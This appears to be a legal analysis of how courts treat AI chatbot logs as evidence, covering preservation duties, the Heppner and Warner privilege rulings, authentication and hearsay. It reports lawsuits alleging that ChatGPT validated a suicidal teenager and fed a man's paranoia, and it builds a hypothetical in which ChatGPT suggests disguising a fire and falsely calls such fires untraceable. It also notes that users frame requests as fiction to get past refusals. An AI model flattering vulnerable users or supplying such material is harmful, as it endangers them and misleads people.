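Parties have a duty to keep relevant evidence once they can reasonably foresee a lawsuit, which may be months before anyone files one. A letter threatening to sue or a person's own plan to sue normally triggers the duty. A chat log can help show when the duty began. A tenant who asks ChatGPT in March whether she has a case against her landlord, then deletes her chats in May, will struggle to argue that she had not foreseen a lawsuit. Kim would have had similar difficulty, because a colleague had warned him about a lawsuit before he asked ChatGPT about the payment.

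Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which limits the penalties OpenAI can face for lost data in the copyright case, also protects individual users in federal court. The rule penalises only the loss of data that cannot be restored or replaced, so someone who has deleted the original may avoid a penalty if an export or a screenshot survives. If the loss harms the other side, the judge may, for example, let the jury hear about the deletion.

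If the party deleted the chats to keep them from the opponent, the judge can even dismiss the case or enter judgment against that party. Carelessness does not justify these penalties. Under the official notes to the rule, judges should also consider that individuals may know less than companies about preserving evidence. State rules can be stricter, and Delaware's also allows severe penalties for reckless deletion.

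What a user has to do to preserve conversations depends on the service. ChatGPT keeps an ordinary conversation until the user deletes it, so the user doesn't have to do anything. Gemini deletes conversations after 18 months by default, and a lawsuit can last longer than that, so a Gemini user would need to change the setting or export the history. The police can have OpenAI preserve an account while they prepare a warrant, but the Stored Communications Act doesn't give private litigants that power. An opponent who learns that a user has deleted a ChatGPT conversation may have less than 30 days to get a court order before OpenAI erases it.

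The closest guide to automatic deletion is a 2023 ruling on workplace messaging. In antitrust litigation over Google's app store, a federal judge in California found that Google had failed in its duty to preserve evidence because it let employees decide whether to keep internal chats that otherwise disappeared after 24 hours. The jury at the later trial could infer that the lost messages would have hurt Google. A company that lets employees decide which of their Copilot or ChatGPT conversations matter to a lawsuit would take a similar risk.

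Temporary chats are harder to classify. Someone who used them before any dispute was foreseeable has broken no duty, but someone who switches to them after receiving a lawyer's letter, and uses them to discuss the dispute, looks more like a person who has turned on disappearing messages. A temporary chat is already a written record, and the user can copy it before closing the window. That weakens any argument the user could make that the duty covers only existing evidence and doesn't require anyone to create a record, just as nobody has to tape their phone calls.

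### When the AI company is the defendant

Chat logs are the central evidence in lawsuits that blame a chatbot for a death. The provider holds the full log, and the person who wrote the prompts has died and cannot log in or explain them. Because the provider is a party to the lawsuit, the family can request the log from it directly.

Whom the family represents can affect whether the provider may hand over the chats. Massachusetts's highest court held in *Ajemian v. Yahoo* (2017) that a dead man's personal representatives could consent to disclosure of his emails under the Stored Communications Act. Relatives acting for a dead user could rely on this reasoning, but a victim's relatives could not. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Connecticut. Her estate claims that ChatGPT had intensified his paranoia. It also accuses OpenAI of citing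 a separate confidentiality agreement to withhold his complete chat history, according to Particle's *Estate Sues OpenAI and Microsoft, Alleging ChatGPT Fueled Murder-Suicide*.

Matthew and Maria Raine had at least some of their son Adam's ChatGPT conversations. Adam died by suicide in April 2025 at the age of 16. His parents sued OpenAI that August and quoted his chats in their complaint. Tuquero (2025), a reporter at the fact-checking website PolitiFact, describes an exchange in which Adam called ChatGPT his only friend. The 384-word reply included "And I'm still here. Still listening. Still your friend." The Raines' lawyer, J. Eli Wade-Scott, said ChatGPT had validated everything Adam told it.

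OpenAI objected in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the complaint over Adam's death had used "selective portions of his chats that require more context". Its court response argued that a full reading of the chats showed ChatGPT had not caused his death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI said ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he had suicidal thoughts years before he first used it.

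OpenAI's figure of 100 referrals is also selective. The complaint says Adam was spending about four hours a day on ChatGPT by March 2025, so the referrals could be scattered among thousands of messages. Their value also depends on what ChatGPT wrote next, because a chatbot can mention a crisis line and then continue the same conversation. The passages the family quoted don't show how typical they were. Anyone comparing the two accounts would need the whole log, including the times of the messages.

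On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy grouped *Raine* with 11 other suits against OpenAI, over the Raines' opposition. His order in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) barred discovery motions until the court system had assigned a judge to the whole group. The two sides still had to discuss outstanding requests in good faith, but a family could not ask a judge to make OpenAI produce more evidence in the meantime.

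The parties also disagreed about how much of Adam's log the public should see. OpenAI filed the transcripts under seal, saying it wanted to limit the sensitive evidence it cited publicly. Sealing protected Adam's privacy but also hid ChatGPT's replies, which could embarrass the company. By December 2025 the family had chosen to keep only part of the transcripts sealed, and OpenAI said it would follow the court's decision on the rest.

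## When existing privilege rules protect a conversation

On 10 February 2026, two federal judges decided whether people could withhold chatbot conversations about their own legal cases. In New York, Judge Jed Rakoff allowed prosecutors to read documents that a fraud defendant had made with Claude. In Michigan, Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti ruled that a woman suing for employment discrimination did not have to hand over her ChatGPT material. Both judges applied attorney-client privilege and work product protection without creating a special rule for AI, and much of the difference between the results comes from what those two rules require.

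### What each rule requires

Attorney-client privilege protects communications between a client and a lawyer that are made to get or give legal advice and that both intend to keep, and do keep, confidential. It applies even when nobody expects a lawsuit, so it can cover a question about a lease or a tax return. It protects what the client and lawyer tell each other but not the underlying facts. A driver who tells his lawyer that he ran a red light can keep that conversation secret, but he cannot use this privilege to refuse to say under oath whether he ran it.

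Clients can lose the privilege by *waiver*, which usually happens when they voluntarily share the communication with an outsider. It generally does not matter who the outsider is.

Work product protection covers material that someone prepares for a current or expected lawsuit or prosecution, even if the material is not a communication. The protection is weaker than privilege in one way, because a judge may order disclosure to a civil opponent who badly needs facts in the material and cannot get them elsewhere. But it is harder to waive. Showing work product to an outsider normally waives the protection only if the outsider is an adversary or is likely to pass it to one.

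Courts disagree about who has to prepare material for it to count as work product. Rule 26(b)(3) of the federal civil rules protects documents prepared by a party or the party's representative. In criminal cases, the federal appeals court that covers New York has described work product more narrowly, as material prepared "by or at the behest of counsel".

### The Claude documents in *Heppner*

Bradley Heppner, a former chairman of the financial company GWG Holdings, received a grand jury subpoena and learned that he was the target of a fraud investigation. He then used Claude in 2025 to prepare reports on his defence strategy and the factual and legal arguments he might make. FBI agents seized papers and devices from his home when they arrested him that November. His lawyers claimed privilege over about 31 documents recording his exchanges with Claude, and prosecutors agreed not to read them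 until Judge Rakoff ruled. Rakoff announced his decision at the hearing on 10 February and gave his reasons a week later in *United States v. Heppner* (Rakoff, 2026).

The opinion indicates that Heppner already had lawyers when he used Claude, and that he used it before his arrest. Agents found the documents when they arrested him, and his lawyers told the court that he had typed in information he had learned from them. The lawyers also conceded that they had not directed him to use Claude. Some accounts of the case conflict with this: AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* calls him unrepresented in one passage, and Baker Botts' *Your AI Conversations May Not Be Privileged* dates the conversations to after his arrest.

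The claim of attorney-client privilege failed on the first element because Claude is not a lawyer, which Rakoff considered enough to decide the issue. Some commentators had argued that typing into Claude is more like using a cloud-based word processor than communicating with someone. Rakoff replied that using a word processor does not make a document privileged either. Quoting an article by the law professor Ira Robbins, he added that every recognised privilege requires "a trusting human relationship", such as one with a licensed professional who owes the client duties and can face discipline.

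Rakoff concluded that Heppner could not reasonably have expected confidentiality, relying mainly on Anthropic's privacy policy of February 2025. Under that policy, Anthropic collected prompts and outputs, used them to train Claude, and could disclose personal data to third parties, including government regulators. It could do so in connection with disputes or litigation even without a subpoena. Rakoff also cited Judge Stein's ruling in the OpenAI copyright case that users had voluntarily disclosed their conversations to the company. He did not discuss in his opinion whether Heppner had allowed Anthropic to train on his chats, a choice Anthropic asked existing users to make later in 2025.

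Rakoff thought the third element, the purpose of the communication, might be a closer call. Heppner's lawyers said he had used Claude for the "express purpose of talking to counsel". Because they had not directed him to use it, Rakoff asked instead whether Heppner had wanted legal advice from Claude itself. He decided that Heppner had not, citing Claude's output that it was "not a lawyer" when the government asked whether it could give legal advice. This is the least convincing part of the opinion, because a disclaimer in reply to prosecutors is poor evidence of what Heppner wanted, especially as he had used Claude to work out his legal defence.

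Rakoff wrote that if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude, Claude "might arguably" have functioned like a professional acting as a lawyer's agent. He was referring to *United States v. Kovel*, a 1961 decision that extended privilege to an accountant helping a lawyer. The remark was not necessary to the ruling, so it does not bind other courts. It also doesn't solve the problem of confidentiality, because an accountant working for a lawyer is expected to keep the client's secrets, but Anthropic's policy would have been the same no matter who suggested using Claude.

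Heppner later gave the documents to his lawyers, but that made no difference, because sending an unprivileged document to a lawyer does not make it privileged. If it did, clients could protect any damaging record by emailing it to their lawyers.

Heppner's lawyers had suggested that the documents were privileged because they contained information from his legal team. In a footnote that may affect more people than the main ruling, Rakoff answered that even if the information had been privileged, Heppner had waived the privilege by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic. On this reasoning, a client who pastes a lawyer's email into a consumer chatbot to have it explained more simply could lose the privilege for the pasted text. The footnote leaves open whether she would also have to hand over the original email.

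The work product claim failed for a different reason. Rakoff was willing to assume that Heppner had prepared the documents in anticipation of litigation, but Heppner's lawyers had not asked him to prepare them, and the documents did not reveal the lawyers' thinking. The lawyers accepted that the documents had affected their strategy later but did not reflect it when Heppner wrote them.

Heppner also cited a rule of criminal procedure that lets a defendant withhold his own defence documents from prosecutors in discovery. Rakoff held that the rule did not apply because agents had seized the documents under a warrant whose validity Heppner did not challenge. The rule might have protected the same documents if prosecutors had requested them in discovery.

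One of Heppner's lawyers, Benjamin O'Neil, warned at the hearing that using the AI documents at trial could turn his own firm into a witness. Rakoff suggested that this would risk a mistrial, according to Law360's *AI Docs Sent By Exec To Attys Not Privileged, Judge Says*. On 7 May 2026, after a three-week trial, a jury convicted Heppner of securities fraud, wire fraud, conspiracy and making false statements to auditors. The prosecutors' summary of the trial in *Public Company CEO And Chairman Convicted Of Fraud* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York) describes falsified emails and backdated documents but does not mention Claude, so the AI documents may have played no part in the verdict.

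### The self-represented plaintiff in *Warner*

Sohyon Warner had lawyers earlier in her lawsuit against Gilbarco and Vontier, but she was representing herself when the dispute over ChatGPT reached the judge. In *Warner v. Gilbarco, Inc.*, Patti (2026) refused the companies' request for her AI logs for several reasons. The companies had filed their motion 18 days after discovery closed. Patti also found that the logs were irrelevant or, at best, not relevant enough to justify the demand. Even if the logs had been discoverable, Warner could protect them as work product, because a litigant without a lawyer has the same right to that protection as one with a lawyer.

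The companies argued that she had waived the protection by using ChatGPT. Patti replied that waiver requires disclosing the material to an adversary or in a way likely to put it in an adversary's hands. He described generative AI programs as "tools, not persons, even if they may have administrators somewhere in the background". He also agreed with Warner that the companies' theory would destroy work product protection for almost all modern drafting, since people now write most documents with some kind of online software.

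Patti did not hold that attorney-client privilege covered the ChatGPT material, and he quoted an earlier decision stating that voluntary disclosure to a third party waives that privilege. In the same order, he also refused to make the companies give Warner two internal investigation reports. He wrote that each side was trying to obtain the other's thought processes while protecting its own.

The late filing was enough to defeat most of the companies' motion, so Patti's comments on ChatGPT carry less weight than if the result had depended on them. They have still been influential, partly because there was little other law to cite.

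### How far the two rulings conflict

The judges do not disagree about attorney-client privilege. Warner had no lawyer, and Heppner had not been talking to his lawyer. If Warner had relied on that privilege alone, she would probably have lost too.

The conflict over waiver is also smaller than some accounts suggest, because *Heppner* did not decide whether sharing material with an AI tool waives work product protection. Foley's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026) describes the case as holding that it does, but Rakoff's comments on waiver concern attorney-client privilege, which disclosure to almost any outsider can destroy. He rejected the work product claim because Heppner's lawyers had not asked for the documents, so he did not need to consider whether using Claude would have waived that protection.

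The judges differ on whether a person can create work product without a lawyer's involvement, partly because Patti was applying the civil rule, which expressly protects documents prepared by a party. *Gen-AI Functions as an Interlocutor* (Langan, Herrera and Nugent, 2026) defends Rakoff, arguing that appeals court precedent in criminal cases bound him, as a trial judge, to the narrower test.

But Rakoff's reasoning goes beyond criminal cases. Heppner's lawyers had cited *Shih v. Petal Card*, a 2021 civil case in which a New York magistrate judge protected a litigant's messages without requiring a lawyer to have directed the work. Rakoff disagreed because he thought the doctrine exists to protect lawyers' thinking. Under his approach, a represented party who prepared for a civil trial alone with a chatbot could also lose protection for those chats, despite the wording of Rule 26(b)(3). His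 opinion does not bind other judges in New York, who may follow *Shih* instead.

### Decisions since February

Most of the later civil rulings follow Patti. In *Morgan v. V2X*, decided in Colorado on 30 March, a magistrate judge extended work product protection to another self-represented litigant's use of AI. The judge accepted that an AI provider technically receives the information but thought it "highly unlikely" that an adversary would get it without some legal process. According to Mondaq, Judge Fischer adopted that reasoning in *Assini v. Hayward*, the New York case about a subpoena to OpenAI, and distinguished *Heppner* because it was a criminal case.

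Baker Donelson's *Are Your AI Chats Discoverable?* suggests that the cases depend on whether the AI user is acting as his or her own lawyer. That would explain *Warner*, *Morgan* and *Assini*, but not *Tate Group v. Legacy*, a Texas ruling of 3 June. The plaintiff there was a company, and companies generally cannot appear in court without a lawyer. Judge Grant Dorfman privately read a company representative's ChatGPT conversations and protected most of them under Texas's broad work product rule, expressly rejecting Rakoff's reasoning.

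The most recent ruling in Crowell (2026), a law firm's tracker of these cases, is *Fontainebleau Florida Hotel v. Boteach*, from 21 October. The federal court in Florida agreed that material can be work product without a lawyer's direction, but refused to protect all of the defendant's AI conversations as a group. He has to produce evidence that he prepared each document in anticipation of litigation. This could be difficult for someone who discussed both a lawsuit and unrelated matters in one long conversation.

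Protection for a conversation may not extend to facts about it. The judge in *Morgan* ordered the plaintiff to name the AI tool he had used, so that the defendant could check whether he had exposed its confidential documents. Dorfman made the Texas plaintiff identify all the discovery material it had shared with ChatGPT. Uploading an opponent's confidential files can breach a protective order, even if the accompanying prompts are work product.

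Expert witnesses get less protection. According to Baker Donelson, the court in *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell Oil* ordered disclosure of the prompts an expert had used to select documents for her analysis, because the other side is entitled to examine an expert's methods. In *Jones v. Delta Air Lines*, a self-represented plaintiff kept ChatGPT open while the airline's lawyers questioned her under oath. When they asked whether she was entering their questions into it, she invoked attorney-client privilege. The judge stopped her from using ChatGPT and reminded her that the privilege requires an attorney.

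All of these decisions come from trial judges or magistrate judges, so none binds courts elsewhere. Heppner could be the first to bring the issue to an appeals court. He has hired new lawyers and plans to appeal, according to Kelly (2026), in *GWG’s Heppner hires Puff Daddy’s attorneys as criminal sentencing looms*. But a defendant normally cannot appeal until sentenced, and on 21 October the court postponed his sentencing without setting a new date. The appeals court could also avoid the privilege question if it finds that the Claude documents did not affect the verdict.

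*Watch out for AI's potential impact on legal privilege* (Jacklin-Levin, 2026) reports that similar disputes have reached courts in South Africa and the United Kingdom. *The AI question your firm's risk committee hasn't thought to ask* (Adhikari, 2026) described privilege over AI-assisted work in Australia as still untested in October 2026. Self-represented litigants may have a good argument for privilege, because Australia's federal Evidence Act protects confidential documents that an unrepresented party prepares mainly for a court case. Canada's Supreme Court held in *Blank v. Canada* (2006) that the country's equivalent of work product protection also covers people without lawyers and does not depend on confidentiality. A Canadian litigant could therefore rely on it even if a chatbot's privacy policy allowed the provider to share what users typed.

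### Is the chatbot a tool or an outsider?

Several critics think Rakoff was wrong to treat Claude as an outsider to whom Heppner had revealed secrets. Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan, and Shlomo Klapper, who founded an AI company that serves courts, argue that he mistook software for a participant in a conversation. According to Langan and colleagues, who summarise the pair's article, McCormack and Klapper would first ask whether the information was privileged and then whether using the software waived the privilege. Sharing a secret with a person is risky because that person may testify, have to produce records or decide to tell someone else, but the two critics argue that Claude cannot testify or choose to reveal anything.

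An AI model cannot be a witness, but the company that runs it can receive a warrant for the conversation log. The possibility of legal process does not by itself distinguish Claude from email. Google can receive a warrant for a client's emails to her lawyer, and those emails do not lose their privilege just because Google stores them.

Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, reach a more moderate conclusion. They agree that Heppner had no privilege, since he was neither communicating with a lawyer nor following one's instructions, but think Rakoff should have relied on that ground alone. Google Workspace and Microsoft 365 have terms similar to Anthropic's, so Rakoff's reliance on Anthropic's privacy policy could threaten privilege for documents that clients write or store online. In 2024, the appeals court above Rakoff's held that Google's terms did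 not eliminate a user's reasonable expectation of privacy in his emails as against the government. That ruling and the Supreme Court's decision in *Chatrie*, issued four months after Rakoff's opinion, concerned searches rather than privilege, but both make it harder to argue that people give up confidentiality by accepting standard terms.

The two authors give the example of a defendant who speaks no English and uses an AI translator to talk to her lawyer. A human interpreter would not destroy the privilege but might cost $50 to $150 an hour. If the cheaper AI translator destroyed it because of the provider's privacy policy, the protection would depend on what the client could afford. This is a strong objection to the waiver footnote. It helps Heppner less, because he was asking Claude to analyse his case, not to convey a message to his lawyers.

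Curl and Kshirsagar also think Heppner would probably have lost if he had written the same reports on a legal pad and the FBI had seized it before he could give it to his lawyer. But in his opinion, Rakoff contrasted the Claude documents with confidential notes that a client writes for a lawyer, which suggests that such notes could be privileged. If so, Heppner might have been protected if he had written the reports by hand instead of using Claude.

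Rakoff's answer about human trust works better against some of these arguments than others. People can speak freely to a lawyer because the lawyer has a duty to keep their secrets and can be punished for betraying them. A chatbot has no such duty, which is a good reason not to treat it as a lawyer under existing law, though a legislature might create a new privilege. This explains why a conversation with Claude is not privileged from the start. But people have no relationship of trust with a translation program or a word processor either, so the lack of one does not explain why advice that was already privileged should lose its protection when a client runs it through software.

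Langan and colleagues offer a better reason to treat chatbots differently from ordinary cloud software. A model trained on a user's prompts might later reproduce some of the text for a stranger. They cite research that extracted training data from several models, including substantial parts of copyrighted books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They acknowledge that the risk may be very small. Models most readily repeat distinctive text or text that appeared many times in training, and a client's private prompt would usually appear only once. The concern does not apply if the provider has agreed not to train on the conversation.

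### How the rules apply to four users

A business account with confidentiality terms addresses Rakoff's concern about the privacy policy, but it does not meet the separate requirements of a lawyer and a request for legal advice. Its main benefit may be to preserve existing protection. In *Morgan*, the judge allowed confidential discovery material to be entered into an AI tool only if the provider had agreed not to train on it or disclose it, and to delete it on request. The judge recognised that this would rule out most free and cheap services and could put self-represented litigants at a disadvantage.

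The contract may not help employees against their own employers. If an employee uses a workplace chatbot to prepare a discrimination claim, the company's administrators may be able to read her strategy. Since the company is her adversary, she might waive work product protection even under Patti's test.

Protection is stronger when a lawyer is involved, particularly for work product. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a 2024 copyright case, authors suing the company had filed examples of ChatGPT summarising their books. OpenAI demanded the rest of their test prompts and outputs, including any that did not support their claims. The court protected the testing as work product, as Akin Gump's *Court Protects AI Prompt Testing as Work Product in Copyright Suit* (2026) explains.

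The table assumes that the conversation concerns the user's own legal problem and that US law applies.

| User | Attorney-client privilege | Work product protection | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone on a consumer account | Probably none, even if the user later sends the chat to a lawyer | None under *Heppner* in a criminal case; possible in a civil case if the user was preparing for litigation, as in *Tate* and *Fontainebleau* | Pasting in a lawyer's advice may waive privilege over it |
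| Directed by a lawyer | Arguable, based on Rakoff's remark about agents | Strong if the work is for litigation | A consumer privacy policy may still defeat confidentiality, so the lawyer should choose a tool with better terms |
| Self-represented | None, because there is no lawyer | Good in civil cases after *Warner*, *Morgan* and *Assini*; unsettled in criminal cases | The user may have to name the tool and identify uploaded discovery material |
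| On a business account with confidentiality terms | Possible if the chat is part of getting advice from a lawyer; the terms alone are not enough | Depends on why the user made the material and, in some courts, on a lawyer's involvement; the terms make waiver less likely | The employer may control the log and any privilege, and may be the user's opponent |

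## Proving that a log is genuine and complete

Even if no privilege protects a chat log, it must satisfy the rules of evidence before a jury can consider it. In US federal courts, the party offering the log must show that it is genuine. The other side can object that parts of it are hearsay, or that an extract is misleading without the rest of the conversation. A hypothetical arson case shows how these rules apply.

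Suppose prosecutors charge Nora Bell with burning down her café for the insurance money. Two weeks before the fire, at 9:14 p.m., someone used her ChatGPT account on the café's tablet to ask for a short story about a woman who sets fire to her failing restaurant. ChatGPT wrote an opening and asked whether the fire should look like an accident. The user replied, "Yes, make it look like an accident." ChatGPT wrote a scene in which the woman leaves oily cloths beside a fryer, and added that investigators can never trace such a fire to a person. The user then typed, "Would insurance pay? I'd never do this to my own place." In the sixth and last message, ChatGPT answered that insurers usually pay if the cause is unknown. Prosecutors want to show the jury only the sentence "Yes, make it look like an accident."

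### Is the record accurate?

Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that an item is what the party offering it claims. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), from the committee that drafts these rules, describes this as a low standard. Even after the judge admits the log, jurors can decide it is fake.

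Prosecutors may not need a live witness to meet this standard, because Rule 902 allows written certificates. An OpenAI employee could certify that the company's system recorded the conversation accurately. An examiner who copied the tablet could certify that the copy matches the original, usually by comparing their *hash values*. These are short codes computed from the data, and changing even one character of the data changes the code. Prosecutors must notify the defence, which can contest either certificate.

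These certificates cover the accuracy of the recording, not the truth of what ChatGPT wrote. Another provision, Rule 901(b)(9), lets a party authenticate the product of a system by showing that the system "produces an accurate result". For a chat log, that should mean the system saved the messages faithfully. ChatGPT's claim about untraceable fires can be false even if the log is accurate. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses a concern that the rule's wording confuses authentication with reliability.

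A copy taken from a user's device may contain less than the server's record. The Digital Forensics Podcast's *AI Chat Forensics* describes researchers who found that ChatGPT's browser files held conversation IDs and times but not the full messages. Claude's browser files could contain whole conversations, and ChatGPT's Windows app left readable text behind even after it was uninstalled. Depending on the software, an extraction might therefore prove only that a conversation took place at a particular time.

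Screenshots are the easiest copies to fake, since anyone can change the text of a web page in a browser before capturing it. But a defendant needs to show more than that faking is possible. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion of a demonstration of how easily someone can fake a text message, because nothing connected the demonstration to the case. If a former employee produced a screenshot of Bell's conversation, showing that OpenAI has no record of it would help Bell more than showing that screenshots can be faked, though deletion might also explain the missing record.

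Furman's committee has drafted a rule on AI fakes, 901(c), but is holding it in reserve. Someone who alleged that generative AI had fabricated an item would first have to present evidence for the claim. The other side would then have to prove that the item was more likely than not authentic, which is a higher standard than the usual one. The draft covers fabricated text as well as images, but not a screenshot that someone altered by hand.

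### What the copies leave out

A genuine copy may still be incomplete. When a ChatGPT user edits an earlier prompt or regenerates an answer, the conversation continues on a new branch from that point. The screen shows only one branch at a time, so a screenshot or printout can look like a continuous conversation even if the user went back several times.

Both sides may want the abandoned branches. If Bell had rejected two versions in which the fire really was an accident, prosecutors could argue that she was looking for a method. If her original request had mentioned a writing class, her lawyer would want the jury to see it. The podcast's host found that his ChatGPT export contained a readable web page and a raw data file. The raw file can preserve branches that the page omits, so a lawyer who accepts only a printout may miss them.

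A transcript may also omit the provider's hidden instructions to the model, often called a *system prompt*, and any memories the service had stored about the user. If Bell had once told ChatGPT that she wrote crime fiction and liked plot suggestions, that memory could explain why ChatGPT proposed an accident. A later export may show her memories as of the export date, which could differ from what the model received on the night. The export will not normally include the system prompt.

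| Copy | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's certified record | Which account sent and received the messages, and when | Who was typing; erased chats; branches and hidden instructions, unless the demand covers them |
| Device extraction | That the conversation, or traces of it, existed on this device | Who was typing; text that exists only on the server |
| User's export | The transcript and its times; sometimes abandoned branches | Deleted chats; the provider's hidden instructions |
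| Screenshot | What appeared on the screen at one moment | Everything outside the frame; data that might expose an alteration |

### Who typed it?

OpenAI can identify Bell's account but not who was using the tablet. In *United States v. Browne* (2016), a federal appeals court held that Facebook's certificate could not by itself authenticate a defendant's chats, because it showed only that certain accounts had exchanged messages at certain times. Other evidence, including testimony from people who had messaged with him, tied him to the account. In *State v. Davenport*, a 2025 North Carolina murder case, the victim's daughter testified that she used Facebook Messenger to communicate with the defendant. The appeals court found no error in admitting photos of the messages, according to the UNC School of Government.

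Nobody at the other end of a ChatGPT conversation can give such testimony, so prosecutors have to rely more on circumstantial evidence. According to HeplerBroom's *Missouri Court of Appeals Reaffirms Requirements for Admitting Text Messages*, a Missouri appeals court required "some proof" of authorship beyond an extraction report from a defendant's phone. The court found that proof in the testimony of a witness who had seen the defendant using a phone around the time of the texts.

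Bell left the tablet unlocked behind the counter, and four employees used it. The words "my own place" suggest that she typed them, though an employee could have done so as a joke. Camera footage showing that she was alone in the café from nine until ten would be much stronger evidence. The podcast's host once investigated a worker who denied logging on to an office computer. He combined camera footage with the building's access-card records to show that nobody else had entered the room.

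Voice input also makes a log harder to verify, because the software may transcribe a word incorrectly or pick up someone else in the room. The host's ChatGPT data included recordings of both sides of his voice conversations. If OpenAI had a recording of Bell's prompts, anyone who knew her voice could identify it. Dictation, which converts speech into a text prompt, may leave no audio to check.

### Hearsay and the user's prompts

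*Hearsay* is a statement that a person made outside the trial and that a party offers as proof that the statement is true. Courts generally exclude it because the jury cannot watch the speaker being cross-examined. Many prompts are not hearsay, because a question or an instruction, such as "Yes, make it look like an accident", usually asserts nothing.

Even when a prompt asserts something, prosecutors can generally use it against the person who wrote it, because Rule 801(d)(2) excludes an opposing party's own statement from the definition of hearsay. Bell could not reasonably object that she had no chance to cross-examine herself. Prosecutors could offer "my own place" as evidence that the writer owned the café, once they had enough evidence that Bell typed it.

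Bell cannot use the same rule to offer "I'd never do this to my own place" as proof of her innocence, because the rule covers only statements offered against the person who made them. Without this restriction, someone planning a crime could write innocent-sounding messages for a future jury and never answer questions about them. The federal agent in the Palisades fire case suspected that Jonathan Rinderknecht asked his question about cigarettes for a similar purpose.

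She could testify and face cross-examination. Her lawyer could also invoke Rule 803(3), a hearsay exception for statements about a person's state of mind at the time, such as an intention or a plan. The sentence describes her attitude that night, though prosecutors would reply that it was a comment on her character. Maine's highest court upheld the admission of Facebook Messenger records in a murder case where the defendant had objected to the use of a similar exception, according to Justia's *State v. Tieman*.

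A different rule applies to witnesses who are not parties. If an employee testified that he had never seen oily cloths in the kitchen, but had told a chatbot otherwise, the defence could use the prompt to challenge his credibility. Federal juries have generally been able to treat such an earlier statement as proof of what happened only if the witness made it under oath. In its minutes, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) expected an amendment that would remove the oath requirement to take effect on 1 December 2026, subject to final approvals.

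### Hearsay and the chatbot's outputs

Only a person can make a hearsay statement under the federal rules, so ChatGPT's outputs are usually not hearsay. Pace Haub Law compares them with breathalyser readings and GPS data, which courts already treat as non-hearsay, but points out that a chatbot can invent facts. Furman supports the same result on practical grounds, because cross-examination is the remedy for hearsay and nobody can cross-examine an AI system.

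Prosecutors might properly offer the output about untraceable fires to show that Bell had read that she would get away with arson. For that purpose, the claim need not be true. But jurors could easily misuse the output by taking it as a fact about fire investigation and concluding that the lack of physical evidence fits her guilt. The judge can tell them to consider it only for its effect on Bell.

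A user can also adopt an output as her own statement. When Bell answered "Yes", she accepted ChatGPT's suggestion for the story. If ChatGPT had asked whether she was planning a real fire, the same answer would have been a confession. The jury would have needed to see the question to understand it.

An output may also repeat what a person said, and that person's words can still be hearsay. In September 2026, a federal magistrate judge in Tampa rejected a translated text message in a contract case, partly because the translator had relied on AI and had sent the original message himself, according to Mealey's *Magistrate Judge* (2026). A chatbot's summary of an email could face a similar objection if a party offered it to prove that the email's claims were true.

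### Restoring the context

Bell's best response to the prosecutors' extract is Rule 106. If one side introduces part of a statement, the other can insist that the jury see any other part, or any other statement, that it should in fairness consider at the same time. Since December 2023, a hearsay objection cannot prevent this.

By itself, "Yes, make it look like an accident" reads like an instruction to an accomplice. The request for a story shows that the sentence concerned a fictional fire, and ChatGPT's question shows that the idea of an accident was not Bell's. A judge should let the jury see both of those messages. But the rule covers only what fairness requires, so the judge might exclude "I'd never do this to my own place" because the earlier messages already correct the false impression.

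The defence may have to argue that ChatGPT's question counts as a "statement" under Rule 106, since elsewhere the rules define a statement as something a person asserts. Losing that argument should rarely keep the question from the jury, because the output is not hearsay and Bell's lawyer could introduce it separately. However, the jury might then see it days after the damaging extract.

Role-play can be harder to recognise than a short story. Suppose Bell had set up the role-play weeks earlier, in a standing instruction that told ChatGPT to act as her accomplice. The conversation from that night might contain no sign of it, so her lawyer would need the instruction as well as all six messages.

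The full exchange might not clear Bell. People sometimes present a question as fiction because a chatbot has refused to answer it directly, and prosecutors could argue that she did this, especially if investigators found oily cloths beside her fryer. Rule 106 lets jurors see the story request when they judge that argument.

No reported decision appears to have applied Rule 106 to a chat log. The closest rulings come from the Palisades case. The Associated Press (2026) reported that, before the first trial, Judge Anne Hwang barred prosecutors from showing the AI-generated images of a burning city, which the defence called prejudicial and out of context. Newsday reported that prosecutors still showed jurors the written prompt, which began with a "burning forest". Jurors also heard the testimony about ChatGPT's objections, so they learned about both sides of the exchange without seeing the images.

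Rinderknecht's lawyer also relied on what the records did not contain, getting a federal agent to agree that investigators had found no searches about arson or how to start a fire, according to the Miami Herald's *In Palisades fire trial, judge bars evidence of alleged burned Bible*. Judge Hwang warned the lawyer against suggesting that Rinderknecht had never threatened to burn anything, because she had excluded evidence that he had. Such an argument also depends on how complete the records are, and is weaker if the user often deleted chats or had a second account.

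### Would proposed Rule 707 apply?

Proposed Rule 707 would make some AI evidence meet the same reliability tests as expert testimony. The original text, quoted in UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, would cover "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert, if the rule on expert testimony would apply to a human witness who said the same thing. When an expert uses ChatGPT, the existing rule on expert testimony already applies. *EDNY Allows Expert's Use of ChatGPT to Confirm Alternative Design* (Cooper, Harmon and Donato, 2025) describes a product liability case in which a New York federal court allowed an expert to use ChatGPT.

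The proposal drew more than 70 written comments, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026). The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) objected that "machine-generated", taken literally, covers any computer printout. The law professor Andrea Roth suggested "computer-generated conclusions" instead, as Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reported.

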